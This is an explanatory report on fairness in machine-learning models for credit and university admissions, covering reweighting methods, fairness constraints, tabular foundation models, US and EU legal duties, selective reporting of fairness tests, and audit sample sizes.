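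Part of the improvement on Adult may come from giving more weight to high earners, who are rare in the data, rather than to any particular group. The adversary gave high weights to all high earners, including those the learner already classified correctly. Importance weights based on both group and outcome also helped Black women more than weights based on group alone (0.932 against 0.883).

### Why adding women made the baseline worse

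Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues then varied women's share of the Adult training data while keeping the total size fixed. They ran each setting ten times and measured AUC for women on the same test set. Adversarial reweighting gave a higher AUC than ordinary training and the earlier method at every share. With ordinary training, AUC for women fell as their share rose.

The cause is how they added women. The file has about two men for every woman, so to reach a high share of women they had to duplicate women's records and discard men's. Suppose a training set of 10,000 records includes 3,300 women. To make it 90% women, a researcher has to draw 9,000 records from those 3,300 women and keep only 1,000 men. The new set still has 10,000 records but describes at most 4,300 people.

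Duplicating a record gives it more weight but adds no information, so this result is compatible with that of Rolf and colleagues, who duplicated no records and found that the error for women fell slightly as their share of the training data rose.

### Can the adversary tell the groups apart?

Adversarial reweighting can help a group only if the features and outcomes contain some information about who belongs to it. To check for this, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each person's race and sex from the other data. They report that it predicted race with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult, 0.94 on the law-school data and 0.61 on COMPAS, and suggest that this difference explains why the method helped on the first two datasets but not on the third.

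These accuracies mean little unless they are compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome. The last column is approximate because it comes from other counts of the same datasets.

| Guess | Linear model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Race, Adult | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Race, law school | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Race, COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sex, Adult | 0.84 | 0.67 |
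| Sex, COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Only the guesses about sex on Adult are clearly better than the simple rule, so the figures for race don't support the explanation. They don't refute it either, because accuracy is a poor measure when one group is so large. The gap in law-school grades means the records do contain information about race, and AUC for the guesses would have shown this.

### Does enforcing fairness improve accuracy?

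A fairness constraint is a rule that a model must satisfy during training, such as equal error rates for men and women. Such rules usually reduce accuracy on data like the training data. But if the training data under-represents a group, a model that serves that group better might be more accurate in the real population. Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when this happens.

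They assume that only the groups' shares differ between the training data and the real population, so any given model has the same error within each group in both. For a rule that requires equal error in two groups, the constraint improves overall accuracy if the majority's real share is below

(minority error without the rule − common error with it) / (minority error − majority error, both without it).

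Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, while the constrained model has an error of 18% for both. The limit on the majority's share is then (30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%. The constraint lowers overall error from 20% to 18% if the majority is 50% of the real population, but raises it from 12% to 18% if the majority is 90%.

Maity and colleagues also prove when a constraint recovers the best possible model for the real population from biased data. For a rule that equalizes both the false negative and the false positive rate, it is enough that:

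- among people with the same group and outcome, every model has the same average loss in the training data as in the real population;
- the best model for the real population already satisfies the rule;
- the bias changed which groups the people with each outcome belong to, but not how common the outcome is overall.

(The proof also allows models that make some decisions at random.)

The second condition is hard to meet. Pfohl and colleagues found that even the best possible model usually has different error rates for different groups. When it does, no constraint of this kind can recover that model. A dataset that lacks high-earning women breaks the third condition, because high incomes become rarer overall.

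Their experiments compared models with and without the rule on two test populations, one resembling the training data and one balanced so that the four combinations of sex and race (white or non-white) were equally common. On COMPAS, the rule raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2% in the balanced population and lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% in the other. On Adult, it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.2% in the balanced population and lowered it from 84.7% to 84.3% in the other.

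Asiaee and Aryan argue that this comparison is unfair to the model without the fairness constraint, though, because that model had no weights to correct for the missing groups. A fairness constraint can act as a crude form of weighting by giving the smaller group more influence on training. They say a researcher should first correct the groups' shares with the best weights and only then add the constraint, to measure how much fairness itself helps or hurts.

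The demonstration used 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them women's, and a test population that was half women. The unweighted model was 74.8% accurate. Requiring demographic parity between men and women raised accuracy to 76.2%, while weighting without the constraint raised it to 77.5%. The constraint therefore seems to improve accuracy by 1.4 points when compared with the unweighted model, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points when compared with the weighted one.

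The argument is sound, but the paper's results are weak evidence for it. Labelling everyone a low earner would be correct for about 79% of a half-female population, which is more than any of the three models achieved. The paper also reports 82.3% accuracy for an unweighted model trained on 1,000 records, only 1% of them women's, and doesn't explain why a more extreme shortage of women gave a much better result.

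In a larger test, Asiaee and Aryan put the true loss of accuracy from parity at 4.6 points, from 83.1% to 78.5%. This must be too high, because labelling everyone a low earner satisfies parity perfectly and loses only about 4 points.

### Equal groups and inconsistent predictions

A model can also treat two groups more equally on average while treating similar people less alike. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of a lender that approves 80% of one type of Black applicant and 20% of another, but 60% and 40% of white applicants of the same two types. If the types are equally common, the lender approves half of the applicants of each race and passes a parity check.

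They illustrate the risk with Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment on Adult. The experiment measured spouse consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same when only the recorded family role changes, for example from "husband" to "wife". Balanced accuracy again gives high and low earners equal weight.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Gap in error rates by sex | Spouse consistency |
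|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.179 | 0.848 |
| Equalizing men and women | 81.5% | 0.082 | 0.807 |
| Treating similar people alike | 79.4% | 0.065 | 0.966 |

Equalizing men and women more than halved the gap between them, but the share of predictions that depended on family role rose from 15% to 19%. One possible reason is that a model can close the gap by scoring wives higher or husbands lower, which makes family role matter more.

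The method in the last row first learns which differences between people are related to race or sex. It then trains the model to keep its predictions accurate when a record changes only in those ways. This made predictions much more consistent and produced the smallest gap, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 3.5 points. Weber and colleagues recommend that lenders use such methods, since nobody can list every subgroup in advance.

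### Adapting tabular foundation models

In October 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* applied group DRO to tabular foundation models. One of these, TabPFN, compares a new person with the people in the example records and assigns those people attention weights that sum to 1. The predicted probability of a high income is the total weight on high earners. If most examples come from one group, the prediction for a person from a small group may depend mostly on people unlike them.

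The method, DR-TFM, changes only how the model distributes this attention. A small network rescales the numbers that represent the new person, which changes whom the model treats as similar. It has 8,320 adjustable parameters, 0.016% of the whole model. The main version works as follows:

1. Sort the training records by outcome, then cluster each set by the model's internal representation. The clusters stand in for the unknown groups.
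2. Use 70% of the records as examples and make predictions for the other 30%.
3. Compute the average loss in each cluster and give more weight to clusters with high losses.
4. Adjust the small network to reduce the weighted loss, and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the highest accuracy for the worst cluster on separate validation records.

In a simulation with two groups of 45% each and two of 5% each, the median share of attention that people in the small groups gave to their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

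The real datasets cover census income, bank marketing, credit-card default, online shopping and taxi trips. For each two-valued attribute, the researchers divided the test data into four groups by attribute value and outcome. They took the lowest accuracy among the four groups and averaged it over the attributes.

| Data | TabPFN | With DR-TFM |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Bank marketing | 43.0% | 80.1% |
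| Credit-card default | 31.1% | 60.4% |
| Online shopping | 58.3% | 81.7% |
| Taxi trips | 58.2% | 72.8% |
| *Average of these five* | *47.9%* | *72.6%* |
| Income, Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Income, Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Income, Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Income, Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Income, Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Income, Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |

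Training the same small network to reduce average loss left the five-dataset average at 47.3%, so the improvement comes from training for the worst cluster. A 2020 clustering method that also uses group DRO but no foundation model reached 62.9%. DR-TFM took about 24 seconds per result, versus 214 for ordinary fine-tuning of TabPFN.

The groups in this test are defined partly by outcome, so accuracy among high-earning women, for example, is one minus their false negative rate. TabPFN's 49% on Adult therefore probably means that it misses about half of the high earners in some groups, as the older classifiers did. Lowering the threshold for a positive prediction would also find more of them, but it would produce more false positives. Some of the improvement from reweighting may be equivalent to lowering the threshold, and the paper's two main measures don't include ordinary accuracy, which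 would reflect any added false positives.

DR-TFM lowered the worst group's accuracy by more than five points both times the model learned from Massachusetts records. TabPFN was already comparatively accurate for the worst group there, which left less room for improvement. The method protects the worst-off cluster of training records, which need not match any group defined by race or sex, and a group with no training records forms no cluster.

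## What US and EU law asks of training data and group testing

A US lender that wants to know whether its model is less accurate for Black applicants usually can't ask applicants their race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status since 1974, and by race, religion, national origin and age since 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex (12 CFR 1002.5), which keeps this information from auditors as well as loan officers.

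Mortgage lenders, however, must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them. Many small-business lenders will have to collect similar data from January 1, 2028, under a rule from the CFPB, the regulator for consumer credit. The 2026 version of that rule drops data on prices and reasons for denial, according to the summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Any lender may also ask as part of a self-test, a study of its own compliance with ECOA, if it tells applicants why it is asking and that they needn't answer.

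### Estimating race from names and addresses

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, lenders mostly estimate race from surnames and addresses, much as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgage applicants. The usual method applies Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and her neighborhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The odds that she is Black are (0.5 × 1) to (0.5 × 4), or 1 to 4, which is a 20% probability. An auditor can then count her as 0.2 of a Black applicant and 0.8 of a white applicant.

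This blurs the groups and can hide a gap. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for white applicants and 70% accurate for Black applicants, who are a tenth of the total. If 60% of the weight in the estimated Black group belongs to people who are actually Black, the audit will find accuracies of about 74% and 79.6%. The measured gap is 5.6 points when the true gap is 10. (This assumes that accuracy doesn't also vary with name or address among people of the same race.)

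### What US credit law asks of training data

ECOA has no general requirement to train on representative data. The closest is Regulation B's definition of a statistically sound scoring system, which a model must meet if it uses age as a predictor. The lender must develop the system from data on creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and must revalidate it periodically. A lender that borrows a system must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. This validation would catch some failures like those that occur when an income model is used in another state, but the definition doesn't require results for each group.

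Until 2026, gaps in training data mattered in law mainly because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. The plaintiff must first show that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, and the lender must then show a business need for it. Even if the lender does so, it loses if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. A model retrained on more of the group's records could be such an alternative.

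The first step in a US disparate-impact test is usually to compare approval rates. If a lender approves 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones, the ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths that employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. A model that approves both groups equally often but picks the wrong people in one of them may never be examined further, however poor its training data.

### The end of the federal effects test

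In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which calls it the "effects test", and it adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives July 21, 2026, as the effective date. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't recognize the effects test, though intentional discrimination remains illegal.

The legal dispute is about ECOA's wording. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) mainly argues that Congress uses phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" when it wants to cover effects, and that ECOA has no such phrase and only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed characteristics. Regulators had relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects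 of a lender's practices.

Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments, point to the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that a neighboring section of the housing law refers to effects while nothing in ECOA does. That difference is real, but it is a weak reason to read two similar bans on lending discrimination so differently. Opponents also note that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional.

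The CFPB worries that lenders will take race into account to avoid liability and will be reluctant to use new methods. Critics answer that it gave no examples of lenders doing so, and that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. Unrepresentative training data illustrates their second point, since it can lead a lender to reject reliable borrowers from one group without anyone intending to.

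The rule doesn't bind courts, which make the final decision on what a statute means. One federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to restore the old protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

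Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, and all lenders are still subject to state law. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its staff's discretionary decisions and had not tested them for disparate impact.

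In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the challenger to show that a gap is statistically meaningful. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to make decisions by race, which federal law forbids.

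Some lenders want to keep testing by group even if the federal rule changes. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their compliance. Their concern is understandable, because if ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, comparing a model's accuracy across groups is harder to describe as a test of compliance.

### Race in university admissions

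Universities usually know their applicants' race, but the law limits how they may use it. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by giving some applicants an advantage because of their race. The ruling rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public universities, and on a civil rights law that applies the same standard to private universities that take federal money. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it bears on a quality such as courage or leadership.

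The ruling is about choosing students and doesn't discuss testing a model's accuracy. A law school that compares enrolled students' predicted and actual grades by race gives no applicant an advantage. LSAC's study of overprediction was a test of this kind. The ruling therefore doesn't appear to bar such tests, although it doesn't expressly protect them.

Acting on the results is legally riskier. Adding a separate intercept for Black applicants to correct the overprediction would lower their scores because of race, and the Court prohibited changing scores because of race. Adding a better predictor for everyone is much safer. Giving Black students' records more weight in training carries a risk somewhere in between, because the finished model would give identical files the same score, but race would have influenced its training.

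### The EU's duties on data

EU law regulates the training data directly. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, and European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and systems that determine access to education among them. For these systems, Article 10 sets requirements for the data that a provider, usually the developer, uses for training and testing:

- The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.
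- As far as the purpose requires, the data must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.
- The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and must take steps to prevent and reduce them.
- The provider must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

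The third duty fits the selective labels problem in lending well. The first is less clear, because "sufficiently representative" could mean only that groups appear in their true proportions, which would help small groups little. Montana's census file, for example, may represent the state's population accurately, but its 20 Black people are too few to measure a model's accuracy for them. The reference to suitable statistical properties supports a stricter reading, under which a provider would need enough records of each group to train and test on.

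Testing by ethnicity requires ethnicity data, which EU privacy law generally protects as a special category, as it does data on health and religion. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender can test for gaps by sex more easily. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. Article 4a replaces a similar permission in the original Article 10.

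In 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to all AI systems, according to a Council of the EU summary. The EU's data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and have a clearly limited scope, as National Law Review reports. The final wording follows their advice on necessity, at least for high-risk systems.

None of these duties on high-risk credit and admissions systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, delayed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 only one had been published, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard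 for how many records of a group are enough.

### Passing a fairness test on chosen data

Even a lender that tests by group can get a misleading result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how a firm that tries many models or test sets can end up with a combination that looks fair only by luck. The paper calls this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until something looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

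They demonstrated it on 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to approve men and women at equal rates, using ten random splits of the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives the difference in approval rates on the test data, first averaged over the ten splits, then for the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model | Average gap, ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
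|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression is by far the worst of the four on average, but a lender could present it as the fairest by reporting only the chosen split.

Small test sets can make the gap between groups look much smaller than it is. Suppose a model's true approval rates are 90% for men and 80% for women, and each test set has 551 people, 110 of them women. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 4 points. Across ten separate test sets, the smallest measured gap would typically be below 4 points, although the true gap is 10.

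A firm can also make the gap between groups look small by testing on a convenient population. Black and colleagues trained income models in California and tested them in Tennessee. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3 points, but its gap in Tennessee was 11.5. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so a firm that monitored accuracy alone would have seen little wrong. They also trained mortgage models in Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and applied them to more rural areas nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6, while its accuracy improved from 82% to 92%. Some of the change in the mortgage results may be noise, because the four accuracies match what a test set of just 127 people would produce.

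Black and colleagues point out that courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that firms should meet a similar standard when they claim that a model is fair. They propose that firms:

- repeat fairness tests over several splits and report confidence intervals, as they already do for accuracy;
- record every analysis they run, and register the planned test in advance;
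- give customers who buy a model a simple way to test it on their own data.

They also suggest that regulators run stress tests on hypothetical applicants that firms haven't seen, and change the test set regularly so that firms can't tune their models to it. This would make it harder for firms to choose convenient data. But hypothetical applicants never repay or default, so a stress test can compare approval rates but not accuracy.

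### How many records an audit needs

Confidence intervals are only useful if the group is large enough. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for the majority and 80% accurate for a small group, and an auditor has 10,000 majority records and n records from the small group. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / n).

By convention, the auditor reports a gap if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. For an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap, the standard error must be at most 5 / (1.96 + 0.84), or about 1.8 points. Solving for n gives about 520 records.

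| Records from the small group | Standard error | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 200 | 2.9 | 42% |
| 520 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 97% |

Adding majority records hardly helps, because the auditor would still need about 500 records from the small group even with unlimited records from the majority. The law-school file with results for 1,368 Black graduates is therefore large enough for this test, but the 1,823-record version, which has perhaps 108, is not.

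The outcomes of all 520 people must be known, and none of them can have been in the training data. If a lender approves 37% of a group's applicants, as in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data, it needs about 1,400 applications to get 520 borrowers.

Detecting a gap in false negative rates takes far more data, because the rates are calculated only from people with the positive outcome. To detect a difference between 40% for men and 45% for women in the census data, an auditor would need about 780 high-earning women, even if the men's rate were known exactly. Since only 10.9% of the women are high earners, the test set would need about 7,100 women, more than the 5,421 in Rolf and colleagues' test set.

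Failing to find a gap also doesn't show that there isn't one. With 100 records, an auditor will miss the five-point gap three times out of four, so a firm with little data on a group will usually pass. Under the standard that Black and colleagues propose, the firm would have to show that the gap is smaller than five points. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, the firm would need about 330 records for an 80% chance of passing. This assumes a test with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model whose gap is exactly five points. If the true gap is three points, the firm would need about 2,800 records.
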